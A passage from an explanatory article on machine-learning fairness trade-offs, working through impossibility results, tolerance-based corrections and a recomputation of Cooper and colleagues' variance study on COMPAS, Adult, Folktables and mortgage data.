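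They then looked for such combinations in real data, using Taiwan Credit, five Folktables tasks, Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese students' grades and the records of 520 patients in Bangladesh. For each of 32 pairs of an outcome and a protected attribute, an optimization program tried to pick a fixed share of people to receive a positive prediction. 30% of the picks had to be wrong, to imitate an imperfect model. Each group's FPR, FNR and share of positive predictions that were correct also had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. The program succeeded for at least one of the shares tried in 29 of the 32 pairs, and for every share in 15. The table gives some of the results.

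| Outcome and groups | Largest base-rate gap (points) | Share of people the program could pick |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan Credit, by sex | 3.3 | Any |
| Folktables income, by sex | 11.4 | Any |
| Taiwan Credit, by education | 14.9 | None |
| Ukrainian exam in German, rural / urban | 18.4 | None |
| Folktables income, by race | 19.6 | 5–50% |
| Diabetes, by sex | 45.3 | 5–10% |

These successes are weaker evidence than they seem because the program had access to everyone's true outcome when making its selections, which a trained model does not. Jiang and Dobriban (2025) object in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* that the approach assumes a classifier that can produce any assignment of labels to the test set.

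Short lists also make the FNR test almost impossible to fail. In the diabetes data, if a list contains 5% of the patients and 70% of the picks are correct, the true positives make up only 3.5% of the sample. Even if all of them were women, the FNR would be about 90% for women and 100% for men, a ratio within the allowed range. A model can therefore have similar FNRs in both groups because it misses nearly everyone who is ill, which makes it of little use to either group.

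### Which standards can hold together exactly

In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie (2025) asked which fairness standards a classifier can exactly meet together when base rates differ. They considered seven, including demographic parity, equal TPRs, equal FPRs and predictive parity. Any two can hold together, but only 5 of the 35 sets of three can, and no set of four can. This leaves 12 "maximal" sets, to which none of the remaining standards can be added.

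Only one of the five workable sets of three includes demographic parity. It combines demographic parity with equal TPRs and equal FPRs, which together are equalized odds. This does not contradict the theorem, because Defrance and De Bie call a combination possible if the entries in the confusion tables can still vary over some range, for a range of base rates. They do not require the predictions to be related to the outcomes, and they state that only an essentially random classifier can meet this set. Their list is therefore not proof that the two standards are compatible.

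### Two situations

The demographic parity gap is the sum of a base-rate part and a weighted average of the TPR and FPR gaps. This formula shows when a correction can reduce both the demographic parity gap and the equalized odds gap. The lender's groups A and B again have base rates of 50% and 20%, but the model's TPR is now 80% in A and 60% in B, and its FPR is 30% in A and 10% in B. Suppose the scores are equally good in both groups, so the lender can move either group between these two operating points. The table shows the effect of making approvals stricter for group A and more lenient for group B.

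| | TPR, A / B | FPR, A / B | Prediction rate, A / B | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% / 60% | 30% / 10% | 55% / 20% | 35 points | 20 points |
| Equalized odds | 70% / 70% | 20% / 20% | 45% / 30% | 15 points | 0 points |
| Compromise | 66.25% / 73.75% | 16.25% / 23.75% | 41.25% / 33.75% | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Demographic parity | 62.5% / 77.5% | 12.5% / 27.5% | 37.5% / 37.5% | 0 points | 15 points |

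The TPR and FPR gaps both favour group A at the start, so equalizing the odds also shrinks the demographic parity gap, as in the earlier example of separate thresholds. The TPR and FPR gaps account for 20 of the demographic parity gap's 35 points, and the base-rate part, 0.3 × 0.5, accounts for the remaining 15.

From the second row on, informativeness stays at 0.5 in both groups and the two gaps add up to 15 points. Each point the lender takes off the demographic parity gap adds a point to the equalized odds gap, which now favours group B. A lender whose gaps were already in these directions would face this trade-off from the start.

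The TPR and FPR gaps can also favour different groups. Which gap matters more then depends on the average base rate. Here that rate is 35%, so each percentage point of FPR gap moves the demographic parity gap almost twice as much as a percentage point of TPR gap.

### The smallest common tolerance

The compromise row shows the smallest tolerance that the lender can meet for both gaps at that level of informativeness. Let B be the base-rate gap times average informativeness. If the TPR and FPR gaps were both smaller than B/2, their weighted average would cancel less than half of B, leaving a demographic parity gap of more than B/2. At least one of the three gaps must therefore be B/2 or larger. In the example, B is 15 points, so the smallest common tolerance is 7.5 points.

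This minimum is small on several benchmarks. For the COMPAS score it is about 1.7 points, because the base rates differ by 12.1 points and average informativeness is only 0.28. On Taiwan Credit, comparing women and men, it is below two points for any model. It is higher on Adult, where a model with an average informativeness of 0.6 could not bring both gaps below about 6 points. The COMPAS score's actual gaps, 24 and 21.4 points, are more than ten times the minimum, so the conflict between the standards explains very little of them. This is the best evidence that people read too much into the impossibility result.

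By the same inequality, if neither gap may exceed a tolerance δ, average informativeness can be at most 2δ/Δ, where Δ is again the base-rate gap. A tolerance of 5 points hardly restricts a model when base rates differ by 10 points, but it caps average informativeness at 0.5 when they differ by 20 points and at 0.33 when they differ by 30.

Bell and colleagues' formula for the share of workable combinations still holds if demographic parity replaces equal accuracy, but different combinations qualify. A model now qualifies when its TPR and FPR are close, as they are in a lottery, rather than when its FPR and FNR are close, as they are in a nearly perfect model. With base rates 30 points apart and a tolerance of 5 points, 56% of all combinations of TPR and FPR pass, but none has an informativeness above a third. A large number of workable models therefore doesn't mean that any of them is good.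 *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about methods that remove group information from a model's inputs: approximate fairness is possible, but the more the base rates differ, the more fairness a developer must give up for the same predictive signal.

With more than two groups, the minimum applies to every pair, so the worst pair sets the tolerance. In Bell and colleagues' Folktables income data, the largest base-rate gap rose from 11 percentage points between the sexes to 20 between racial groups and 30 between groups defined by both race and sex.

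### When a model can reach the minimum

A model reaches the minimum only if the TPR gap and the FPR gap are both exactly B/2, in favour of the group with the lower base rate. Informativeness is then the same in both groups, so on a plot of TPR against FPR the groups are at different points on a line parallel to the chance diagonal. Each group's ROC curve must be on or above the line at that group's point. If the curve is above the point, the lender can reach the point by making some decisions at random.

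In the example, a lender can reach both points by choosing at random between two thresholds for each applicant. One threshold has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10%, and the other has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30%. If the scores were worse for group B, so that its curve never rose more than 0.4 above the diagonal, the lender could not keep informativeness at 0.5 in both groups. Lowering group A's informativeness to 0.4 as well would reduce the minimum to 6 percentage points, but it would also make decisions about group A worse.

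The kind of model matters here because adjusting thresholds does little for a fully grown decision tree. If such a tree had the same starting rates as the lender's model, the lender could still equalize the odds by refusing a randomly chosen one in six of the group A applicants the tree approved, and approving a randomly chosen one in six of the group B applicants it refused. Both groups would then have a TPR of 66.7% and an FPR of 25%.

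The demographic parity gap would fall from 35 points to 12.5, which is lower than the 15 points in the table, but only because the decisions are less informative. The error rate would rise from 16% to 26.7% in group B and from 25% to 29.2% in group A. A lender who could adjust thresholds would have error rates of 22% in group B and 25% in group A. A pruned tree, with larger and more mixed leaves, has more than two distinct scores and would lose less accuracy.

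### Imposing several standards at once

A tolerance is useful in practice only if a developer can find a model that meets it. *FACT* (2020) contributed to the search for such models by expressing most group fairness standards as linear or quadratic functions of the groups' confusion tables, which turns the search into an optimization problem.

Jiang and Dobriban's method also works on a trained model. It plots each group's ROC curve on held-out data and finds which combinations of TPR and FPR are achievable, including those that require randomizing some decisions. It then looks for the most accurate combination that keeps every gap within its tolerance. Demographic parity, equal TPRs and equal FPRs are all linear in the groups' rates, so linear programming handles them exactly. Predictive parity involves a ratio, so the method tries a series of values for that ratio and solves a linear program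 for each. If no combination meets all the tolerances, the method loosens them all by the same factor. This was rarely necessary in their experiments, and when it was, the factor was close to one.

They tested it on a small neural network, applying four standards at once, each with a tolerance of 5 points. The table shows averages over 50 random splits of the data. The COMPAS figures compare two groups, and the Folktables figures compare five and give the largest difference between any two.

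| | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | TPR gap | FPR gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, before | 68% | 28 | 27 | 19 | 7 |
| COMPAS, after | 61% | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Folktables income, before | 79% | 25 | 24 | 9 | 23 |
| Folktables income, after | 69% | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Unlike Bell and colleagues' search, this method used no true outcomes from the test set, yet its accuracy was within about a point of that of an optimizer with access to them. The method needs only a model's scores, so a logistic regression or a random forest could replace the neural network.

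The loss of 7 to 10 points of accuracy is considerable, but most of it seems to come from enforcing predictive parity. When Jiang and Dobriban corrected for demographic parity alone, the demographic parity, TPR and FPR gaps on COMPAS were all 6 points or less, and accuracy was 67%.

Two older methods for imposing several fairness standards at once did much worse on COMPAS. One left a demographic parity gap of 26 points. The other reduced the average gaps to about 5 points, but only half of its predictions were correct. A developer's failure to meet a tolerance may therefore be due to a poor method rather than an impossible target.

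Fairness gaps that a developer doesn't constrain can grow sharply. In another test on the Folktables income task, Jiang and Dobriban required similar TPRs, predictive parity and equally reliable negative predictions, each within 10 points. Accuracy fell to 57%, the demographic parity gap doubled to 48 points, and the FPR gap rose from 9 to 57 points.

A tolerance can also preserve accuracy, because accuracy tends to fall fastest when the last part of a gap is removed. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) measured this in simulations of models that predict a number instead of a class. In one simulation, removing almost half of the gap increased error only about a quarter as much as exact parity did.

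*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) questions a different premise, that people behave the same way whatever rule the decision-maker adopts. If people respond to the rule, equal error rates and predictive parity can hold together even when the groups face quite different costs. This result does not remove the conflict between equal error rates and demographic parity.

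### Objections to tolerances

Critics can say that a tolerance is arbitrary, and that a developer who chooses it after seeing the results can pass any model. Bell and colleagues recommend setting it beforehand with the people affected and with experts in the field. It also matters whether the tolerance is expressed as a difference or a ratio. In their example, false positive rates of 0.2% and 4% are within 5 percentage points of each other although one is 20 times the other, so they used ratios in their experiments.

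Ratios have their own weakness, because a lender can improve them by approving more people in every group. With base rates of 50% and 20% and equal error rates, a lender meets the four-fifths rule only if its TPR is no more than twice its FPR. The lender in the second row of the earlier table, with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 20%, fails. It would pass if it approved 80% of the applicants who would repay and 40% of those who would default, twice its current share of defaulters. The compromise with two gaps of 7.5 points also passes, with a ratio of 0.82 between the groups' prediction rates.

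Another objection is that a small gap can affect many people. If each group in the example had a million applicants, the compromise would still approve 75,000 fewer people in group B than in group A. It would also approve 37,500 fewer creditworthy people in group A than if group A had group B's TPR, so members of both groups would have grounds for complaint. Defenders of the compromise can reply that every equally informative alternative leaves a larger gap on one side. Exact equalized odds would approve 150,000 fewer people in group B than in group A, and exact demographic parity would double the shortfall among creditworthy people in group A to 75,000. This reply assumes that the two complaints carry equal weight, which can't be determined from the arithmetic.

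Sampling error makes it hard to tell whether a model is within its tolerance. A German Credit test set of 300 people includes about 24 younger borrowers with bad credit. If their true FPR were 40%, the measured rate would have a standard error of 10 points, which is twice the usual tolerance. Measuring the difference between two rates near 30% to within 2.5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,600 people with the relevant outcome in each group.

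COMPAS is too small for that. In Jiang and Dobriban's COMPAS results, the demographic parity gap averaged 5 points with a standard deviation of 3 points across the 50 splits, so it must have exceeded the tolerance in many of them. They counted a standard as met if the average was within two standard deviations of the target, so a predictive parity gap of 7 points passed. On the much larger Folktables data, the standard deviation of the demographic parity gap was only 1 point.

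## The case that much of the measured gap is noise from training

A model's gaps depend partly on which examples happen to be in its training data. If a lender had used the same method on a slightly different sample of past loans, it would have produced a different model, with different mistakes and different gaps. Cooper and colleagues argue that this chance variation accounts for most of the unfairness reported on the standard benchmarks, and they write that the impossibility theorems "seem to miss the point". If they are right, many corrections target gaps that would vanish if developers trained more models and averaged the results, and the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds would rarely matter in practice.

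Their experiment shows that single models vary a great deal, but their tables count errors in an unusual way that makes the gaps look small. After conversion to the usual rates, the average COMPAS model has an equalized odds gap of 10 to 16 points, depending on the kind of model, and combining many models makes the gap larger.

### Training the same model a thousand times

Cooper and colleagues set aside 20% to 30% of each data set for testing. From the rest, they made 101 training sets by bootstrapping, which means drawing rows at random and putting each one back before the next draw, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. They trained one model on each set and had all 101 models classify the same test cases. For most data sets they did this with ten different training-test splits, which gave 1,010 models of each kind. They kept each method's settings fixed so that differences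 between the models would come from the data.

The researchers used COMPAS, Adult, German Credit, Taiwan Credit, three Folktables tasks for California, and the New York and Texas mortgage data. For COMPAS, they compared white defendants with everyone else. They note that most earlier studies drew conclusions from a handful of models. They also tried to repeat some well-known experiments, but the code was almost never available.

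Their main measure is self-consistency, the chance that two models picked at random agree about a given person. Suppose that B₀ of the B models predict negative for that person and B₁ predict positive. There are B(B − 1)/2 pairs of models, and B₀B₁ of those pairs disagree, so

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

With 101 models, it is 1 when they all agree, about 0.70 when they split 83 to 18, and just under 0.5 when they split 51 to 50.

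Many predictions were unstable. With random forests on COMPAS, about half the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, which made their predictions in effect coin tosses. Logistic regression was steadier on the same data, with an average self-consistency of 0.88.

The formula for self-consistency does not use the true outcome, so all 101 models can agree and still be wrong. On COMPAS, self-consistency was almost the same for both groups, but on Adult the forests disagreed more often about men than about women, nearly all of whom have low incomes.

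### Ensembles that can abstain

The usual remedy for unstable models is bagging, the method behind random forests. Cooper and colleagues object that its majority vote can decide a case by 51 votes to 50, a result that two more models might have reversed. Their algorithm predicts only when self-consistency reaches a chosen level, and otherwise abstains. They set the level at 0.75, which requires at least 87 of 101 models to agree.

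Two versions of the abstention rule were tested. Simple ensembling applies it to 101 ordinary models. Super ensembling applies it to 101 bagged models, each a majority vote of 15 to 51 models, depending on the data set. The extra round of voting removes much of the disagreement among the models, so super ensembling abstains less often.

The people an ensemble skips are hard to classify. On Adult, single random forests had an average error rate of 17%. Simple ensembling had an error rate of 8% on the people it classified and nearly 40% on those it skipped. Someone still has to decide the skipped cases, and there can be many. With decision trees on COMPAS, simple ensembling skipped more than 60% of defendants. It can also skip one group more often than another. With random forests on Adult, it skipped 28% of men and 11% of women.

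Cooper and colleagues calculate fairness only on the people an ensemble classifies. On COMPAS, they report gaps in false positive and false negative rates of 1.4 to 4.5 points after ensembling, and smaller gaps for the average single model. ProPublica had found gaps of about 20 points in the commercial score. Cooper and colleagues conclude that almost every task is close to fair before any correction, with Adult as one of two exceptions.

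### Converting the printed error rates

The appendix tables give false positives and false negatives as shares of the whole group, although the paper's text defines FPR and FNR in the standard way. For example, the printed FPR of 14.7% and FNR of 18.3% for non-white defendants under logistic regression add up to the printed error rate of 33.0%, which would be impossible with standard rates.

The tables contain enough information to recover the standard rates. As shares of the group, the prediction rate is true positives plus false positives, and the base rate is true positives plus false negatives. Therefore

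base rate = prediction rate − false positive share + false negative share.

Dividing the false negative share by the base rate gives the FNR, and dividing the false positive share by one minus the base rate gives the FPR. For logistic regression on COMPAS, averaged over single models, the results are:

| | Non-white | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction rate, as printed | 45.3% | 30.8% | 14.5 |
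| "FPR", as printed | 14.7% | 12.6% | 2.1 |
| "FNR", as printed | 18.3% | 20.7% | 2.4 |
| Base rate, recovered | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 |
| FPR, converted | 28.8% | 20.6% | 8.1 |
| FNR, converted | 37.4% | 53.2% | 15.8 |

The base rates in the tables for trees and forests agree to within 0.1 points, as they should, because the base rate depends on the data, not the model.

The equalized odds gap is therefore 15.8 points, not the printed 2.4. The printed gap is small because two differences offset each other: the average model misses a larger proportion of the white defendants who are later rearrested, but a smaller proportion of white defendants are rearrested.

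On Adult, the conversion reverses the direction of the gap. The converted FNR for random forests is 46% for women and 37% for men, so the forests misclassify high-earning women more often. The printed false negative figures are lower for women (5.3%) than for men (11.6%) because only 11% of the women have high incomes, compared with 32% of the men.

The prediction rates need no conversion, and they don't support the claim either. Cooper and colleagues judge fairness by error rates, so they don't use the demographic parity gap to reach their conclusion. In their tables, that gap is 14.5 points for logistic regression on COMPAS and 18 to 20 points on Adult.

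The models are close to fair on some tasks. On Taiwan Credit, the gaps between women and men in equalized odds and demographic parity are both less than 3 points for all three kinds of model. On the California income task, trees and forests nearly meet equalized odds between the sexes but have a demographic parity gap of more than 7 points.

The error is more serious because the study is influential. A. Feder Cooper's dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), includes the study as a chapter and describes its lessons as a starting point for work on law and policy. A regulator who trusted the printed figures would conclude that models trained on COMPAS treat the two groups almost equally.

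### Averaging makes the gaps larger

If training noise caused the COMPAS gaps, averaging over more models would shrink them. The 15.8-point gap is already an average over 1,010 models. Cooper and colleagues later trained 100,100 logistic regressions on the same data, and their figures, combined with the same base rates, again imply a gap of about 15 points.

The FNR gap is also too large to be sampling error. The dataset contains roughly 2,000 non-white and 800 white defendants who were rearrested, so the gap's standard error is only about 2 points.

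Ensembling, which is meant to remove noise, widened both gaps for all three kinds of model. In the table, "skipped" is the share of each group (non-white / white) for which the ensemble made no prediction. The gaps are in percentage points.

| COMPAS | Skipped | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, average single model | – | 14.5 | 15.8 |
| Logistic regression, simple ensembling | 23% / 22% | 18.7 | 21.4 |
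| Logistic regression, super ensembling | 4% / 4% | 15.6 | 17.8 |
| Decision tree, average single model | – | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Decision tree, simple ensembling | 62% / 64% | 22.9 | 23.8 |
| Decision tree, super ensembling | 12% / 15% | 15.8 | 14.6 |
| Random forest, average single model | – | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| Random forest, simple ensembling | 54% / 54% | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Random forest, super ensembling | 11% / 11% | 18.6 | 17.0 |

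The results for simple ensembling are hard to interpret because the ensemble classifies a different set of people than the single models do. Among the white defendants whom the tree ensemble classified, for example, the base rate was 30%, compared with 39% among all white defendants. Super ensembling is a better test because it skips far fewer people, and it also widened both gaps. The gaps grew slightly for logistic regression, which is already stable, and by about 5 points for trees and forests.

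A simple model explains why noise would hide a gap. Suppose that a share r of the decisions in each group are effectively coin tosses and the rest follow a stable pattern. If the stable part has a TPR of t, the overall TPR is

(1 − r)t + r/2.

The term r/2 is the same for both groups, so it cancels out of the difference between them. The TPR gap is therefore (1 − r) times its stable size, as are the FPR gap, the demographic parity gap and informativeness. If half the decisions were coin tosses (r = 0.5), a stable gap of 24 points would measure as 12. Real decisions don't divide neatly into stable and random ones, but an unstable tree resembles the earlier lender who narrowed both gaps by deciding some applications at random.

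Khan, Herasymuk and Stoyanovich (2023) had reported a similar pattern in *On Fairness and Stability*. In their experiments, variance sometimes had a corrective effect, and decision trees on COMPAS were less stable but had more equal systematic errors between groups. Greater stability could also make a model less fair, as it did on COMPAS with XGBoost, which builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

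The conversion also changes the Adult result that Cooper and colleagues use to illustrate their algorithm. They report that simple ensembling with forests reduced the FNR gap from 6.3 to 4.1 points, but the converted FNR gap rose from about 10 to 17 points. The FPR gap fell from 10 to below 4, so the ensemble treated low earners more equally, but the equalized odds gap increased.

This can also happen in large data sets. The New York mortgage data contain 244,107 applications, yet simple ensembling with forests widened the gap in false positive rates between Hispanic and other applicants from about 7 to 18 percentage points. The outcome here is the lender's own decision, so a false positive is an applicant whom the lender turned down but the model approved. Of the turned-down applicants it classified, the ensemble approved 19% of those who were Hispanic and 37% of the others.

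### How much single models vary

The argument about variance is much stronger for single models than for averages. Cooper and colleagues list the most extreme of their 1,010 COMPAS forests. The table converts the figures for three of them using the average base rates of 49% and 39%. The results are approximate because base rates vary slightly between splits. Each pair gives the figure for non-white defendants first.

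| Forest | Error rate | FPR | FNR | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives most tilted towards non-white defendants | 37% | 39% / 17% | 39% / 56% | 23 | 23 |
| False positives most tilted towards white defendants | 36% | 34% / 35% | 36% / 42% | 5 | 6 |
| False negatives most tilted towards non-white defendants | 38% | 33% / 26% | 47% / 47% | 6 | 7 |

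All three forests were trained with the same method on the same data file, and their error rates are almost equal, but one has gaps of 23 points and another has gaps of 5 and 6. A researcher who trained only one forest could have reported either result. Many published comparisons of fairness methods use only a few models each, so differences of a few points may mean very little.

Retraining seems to move the COMPAS gaps between roughly zero and more than 20 points, but seldom to reverse them. Cooper and colleagues instead describe some forests as unfair to one group and others as unfair to the other, so that the unfairness averages out. The extreme cases no longer show this after conversion. Even the three forests with the greatest excess of false positives among white defendants have nearly equal FPRs in the two groups, and the three with the greatest excess of false negatives among non-white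 defendants have nearly equal FNRs.

Some of this variation comes from the choice of test set. The three forests whose false positives tilted most towards non-white defendants all came from one of the ten splits. The three with the largest excess of errors among white defendants also shared a split. If resampling the training data were the only cause, the extreme forests would probably be spread across more splits. A developer who retrains a model many times but always tests it on the same people will therefore underestimate the uncertainty.

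German Credit is the dataset where noise clearly exceeds the gaps. Cooper and colleagues trained just over a million random forests across 1,000 splits of their 690 borrowers, few of whom were women. The average error rate was 28.8% for women and 27.9% for men, a gap of 0.9 points, but the standard deviation was 6.4 points for women and 2.3 for men.

If the two rates vary independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 6.8 points. Most papers report the gap without its sign, and the average gap measured this way would be more than 5 points even if the true gap were zero. Much of the measured gap is then noise, and a correction that appears to remove it may have done nothing.

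Even the base rate varies between these test sets. The tables for logistic regression and random forests imply that about 80% of the women in the test sets were good credit risks, but the table for decision trees implies 73%. The kind of model cannot affect this figure, so the difference must come from which women happened to be in the test sets.

### Many models with the same accuracy

Researchers use the term "predictive multiplicity" for a set of models that are about equally accurate but make conflicting predictions about the same person. Work on the subject usually looks for a good way to choose one of these models. Cooper and colleagues prefer to combine all the models that a training method produces, because choosing one makes the person's result depend on which model was chosen.

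A developer could try to use multiplicity to reduce both gaps at once, by training a thousand forests and keeping the one with gaps of 5 and 6 points, with no apparent loss of accuracy. That forest's gaps would probably be larger on new defendants, because the best of a thousand results is partly luck. The developer would need a fresh test set to find out how much of the improvement was real.

A developer can search for a flattering fairness result. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a paper on the reproducibility of fairness audits, reviews evidence that group fairness measures vary substantially between training runs. It also cites an analysis in which one model received very different fairness scores depending on design and evaluation choices, which somebody could use to "hack" the measure. Averaging over training runs does not prevent this kind of manipulation, because the analyst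 can still choose the groups, the threshold and the treatment of missing data. An auditor would need to settle those choices before seeing any results.

Disagreement between models can also affect what people can do about a refusal. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) studies recourse, the changes a person could make to get a better decision. The experiments used sets of 24 linear models on datasets including COMPAS and German Credit. Recourse success generally differed more between groups when a change had to work across competing models than when it had to satisfy one model at a time. A larger budget for changes narrowed the differences in some cases and widened them in others.

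Multiplicity may be a smaller problem than the number of possible models suggests. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that a thousand distinct models do little harm if they agree about nearly everyone, and their predictions may overlap much more than a worst-case analysis implies. The paper proposes measuring self-consistency only among models that already meet a fairness standard, which would show how arbitrary the decisions remain after a correction.

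In the same study, researchers also used an algorithm to label what happened to many more people after release, instead of relying on proxy labels or outdated records. The additional outcomes made the models more accurate and narrowed the error-rate gaps between groups. Retraining on resampled copies of the old records could not have done this, because the same outcomes would be missing or wrong in every copy.

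## How the three kinds of model differ before any correction

The choice of model alone can change both gaps by several points before any correction. When Cooper and colleagues used random forests instead of logistic regression, both gaps were smaller in 9 of 15 comparisons between groups and larger in 4. In the other 2, one gap fell and the other rose. The equalized odds gap changed by up to 10 points and the demographic parity gap by up to 5. But no kind of model had the smallest gaps on every data set, and other studies rank the models differently.

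### The gaps in one large experiment

The table gives the average gaps for single, uncorrected models, after converting Cooper and colleagues' printed shares to ordinary rates. Each row averages 505 or 1,010 models. The group with the higher base rate comes first. Each gap is that group's rate minus the other's, in percentage points, so a negative gap means the group with the lower base rate has the higher rate. Rounding in the printed tables can shift the converted gaps by a few tenths of a point.

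| Data set and groups | Model | Error rates | Error gap | Demographic parity gap | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, non-white / white | Logistic regression | 33.0% / 33.2% | −0.2 | 14.5 | 15.8 | 8.1 |
| | Decision tree | 38.8% / 38.2% | 0.6 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 6.5 |
| | Random forest | 36.9% / 35.9% | 1.0 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Adult, men / women | Logistic regression | 19.1% / 7.8% | 11.3 | 18.3 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
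| | Decision tree | 23.1% / 10.8% | 12.3 | 20.3 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| | Random forest | 21.2% / 9.0% | 12.2 | 20.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Taiwan Credit, men / women | Logistic regression | 20.9% / 17.8% | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| | Decision tree | 29.1% / 26.8% | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| | Random forest | 23.3% / 20.5% | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| California income, men / women | Logistic regression | 22.4% / 21.5% | 0.9 | 2.7 | −4.1 | −3.3 |
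| | Decision tree | 25.8% / 24.4% | 1.4 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| | Random forest | 22.4% / 21.0% | 1.4 | 7.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| California income, white / non-white | Logistic regression | 22.2% / 21.6% | 0.6 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| | Decision tree | 25.6% / 24.5% | 1.1 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| | Random forest | 22.2% / 21.0% | 1.2 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| California employment, men / women | Logistic regression | 20.8% / 25.8% | −5.0 | −4.3 | −4.4 | −11.2 |
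| | Decision tree | 20.0% / 24.8% | −4.8 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −8.1 |
| | Random forest | 19.2% / 24.0% | −4.8 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −8.2 |
| New York mortgages, white / non-white | Logistic regression | 16.9% / 19.7% | −2.8 | 11.5 | 5.1 | 15.8 |
| | Decision tree | 19.6% / 22.7% | −3.1 | 6.2 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| | Random forest | 17.4% / 20.7% | −3.3 | 7.9 | 3.2 | 5.9 |

On COMPAS, the decision tree has the smallest gaps and makes the most mistakes. In both groups, it misclassifies about five more people per hundred than logistic regression.

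On California income, comparing men and women, the forest and logistic regression are almost equally accurate but have different gaps. The forest nearly meets equalized odds and has a demographic parity gap of 7.4 points. Logistic regression has a demographic parity gap of only 2.7 points because it is more likely to predict a high income for a woman than for a man with the same true outcome, which counteracts women's lower base rate. Its equalized odds gap is 4.1 points. Even without correction, it is therefore within a point of the best compromise for a model this informative, which keeps both gaps to about 3.2 points.

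Trees and forests have smaller gaps than logistic regression on both measures when predicting who has a job. In the California data, 49% of men and 42% of women are employed, yet logistic regression predicts employment more often for women. It wrongly classifies 35% of women without jobs as employed, compared with 24% of men without jobs. The forest lowers these rates to 27% and 19%, which almost closes the demographic parity gap but leaves an equalized odds gap of 8 points.

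The choice of model matters most on the New York mortgage data. Among applicants the lender had turned down, logistic regression approves 54% of white applicants and 38% of the others, while the decision tree approves 44% and 41%.

The ranking of the three models can reverse on the same task when different groups are compared. On California income, logistic regression has the smallest demographic parity gap by sex and the largest by race. On the Texas mortgage data, its equalized odds gap is the smallest of the three between white and non-white applicants (0.9 points) and the largest between Hispanic and other applicants (11.2 points). Cooper and colleagues withheld race and sex from training, so the model for each task is the same in both comparisons.

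The full set of 15 comparisons covers eight prediction tasks and leaves out German Credit, which has too few women for a reliable ranking. Logistic regression has the largest equalized odds gap in 11 of them. The decision tree has the smallest in 10, sometimes by only a tenth of a point, but it has the highest error rate on seven of the eight tasks. Because the comparisons overlap (the three for Texas use the same applicants), they are weaker evidence than 15 separate data sets would be.

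The tables' margins of error can't be used to judge whether these differences are real. The ± figure beside each gap in the appendix is the difference between the two groups' standard deviations, which can be zero even when the gap varies a lot. For example, the false positive gap for logistic regression on COMPAS is 2.1 ± 0.0 in the appendix and 2.1 ± 1.8 in the main text. If the groups are treated as independent, combining their standard deviations correctly gives a standard deviation of about 1.9 points for logistic regression's demographic parity gap on COMPAS and 1.5 for the tree's. The difference of 4.4 points between their average gaps is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of splits. On the California data, the same calculation gives less than 0.4 points.

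### How much of the demographic parity gap comes from base rates

The demographic parity gap has a base-rate part and a part from unequal error rates. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the base rates differ by 10.0 points and average informativeness is 0.30, so the base-rate part is 3.0 points. The TPR gap of 15.8 points has a weight of 0.44 and adds 6.9 points, and the FPR gap of 8.1 points has a weight of 0.56 and adds 4.6. All three terms add up to the full gap of 14.5 points. The next table gives the two parts for each kind of model, in the order logistic regression / tree / forest.

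| Data set and groups | Base-rate part | Error-rate part |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 3.0 / 2.1 / 2.5 | 11.5 / 8.0 / 10.5 |
| Adult, sex | 10.2 / 9.7 / 10.0 | 8.1 / 10.6 / 10.0 |
| Taiwan Credit, sex | 0.7 / 0.7 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 1.4 / 1.6 |
| California income, sex | 6.3 / 5.6 / 6.4 | −3.6 / 1.9 / 1.0 |
| California income, race | 4.6 / 4.1 / 4.6 | 4.6 / 2.9 / 3.8 |
| California employment, sex | 3.8 / 3.9 / 4.0 | −8.1 / −4.4 / −4.3 |
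| New York mortgages, race | 3.7 / 3.5 / 4.0 | 7.8 / 2.7 / 3.9 |

The part of the demographic parity gap that comes from base rates varies by less than a point between the three models on every data set. In principle, a more informative model worsens the conflict between equalized odds and demographic parity, but these models are too similarly informative for that to matter. They differ most on COMPAS, where the base-rate gap is small. Their demographic parity gaps differ almost entirely because their errors fall differently on the two groups.

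This explains when changing the model reduces both gaps. On the New York mortgage data, COMPAS and California income by race, unequal error rates add to the demographic parity gap that base rates create, so a model with more equal error rates also has more equal prediction rates. On Adult, about 10 points of logistic regression's 18.3-point demographic parity gap come from base rates and would remain even if the model met equalized odds at the same informativeness.

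On California income by sex, base rates alone would give logistic regression a demographic parity gap of 6.3 points, but its errors favour women and reduce the gap to 2.7. The random forest's error rates are nearly equal for men and women, which removes this offset and widens the gap. On employment, logistic regression's errors favour women so strongly that their effect on the gap is twice that of base rates, in the opposite direction. Trees and forests halve the effect of the errors, which reduces both the demographic parity gap and the equalized odds gap.

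### Why the models might differ

Several mechanisms could produce these differences, and researchers have tested only some of them.

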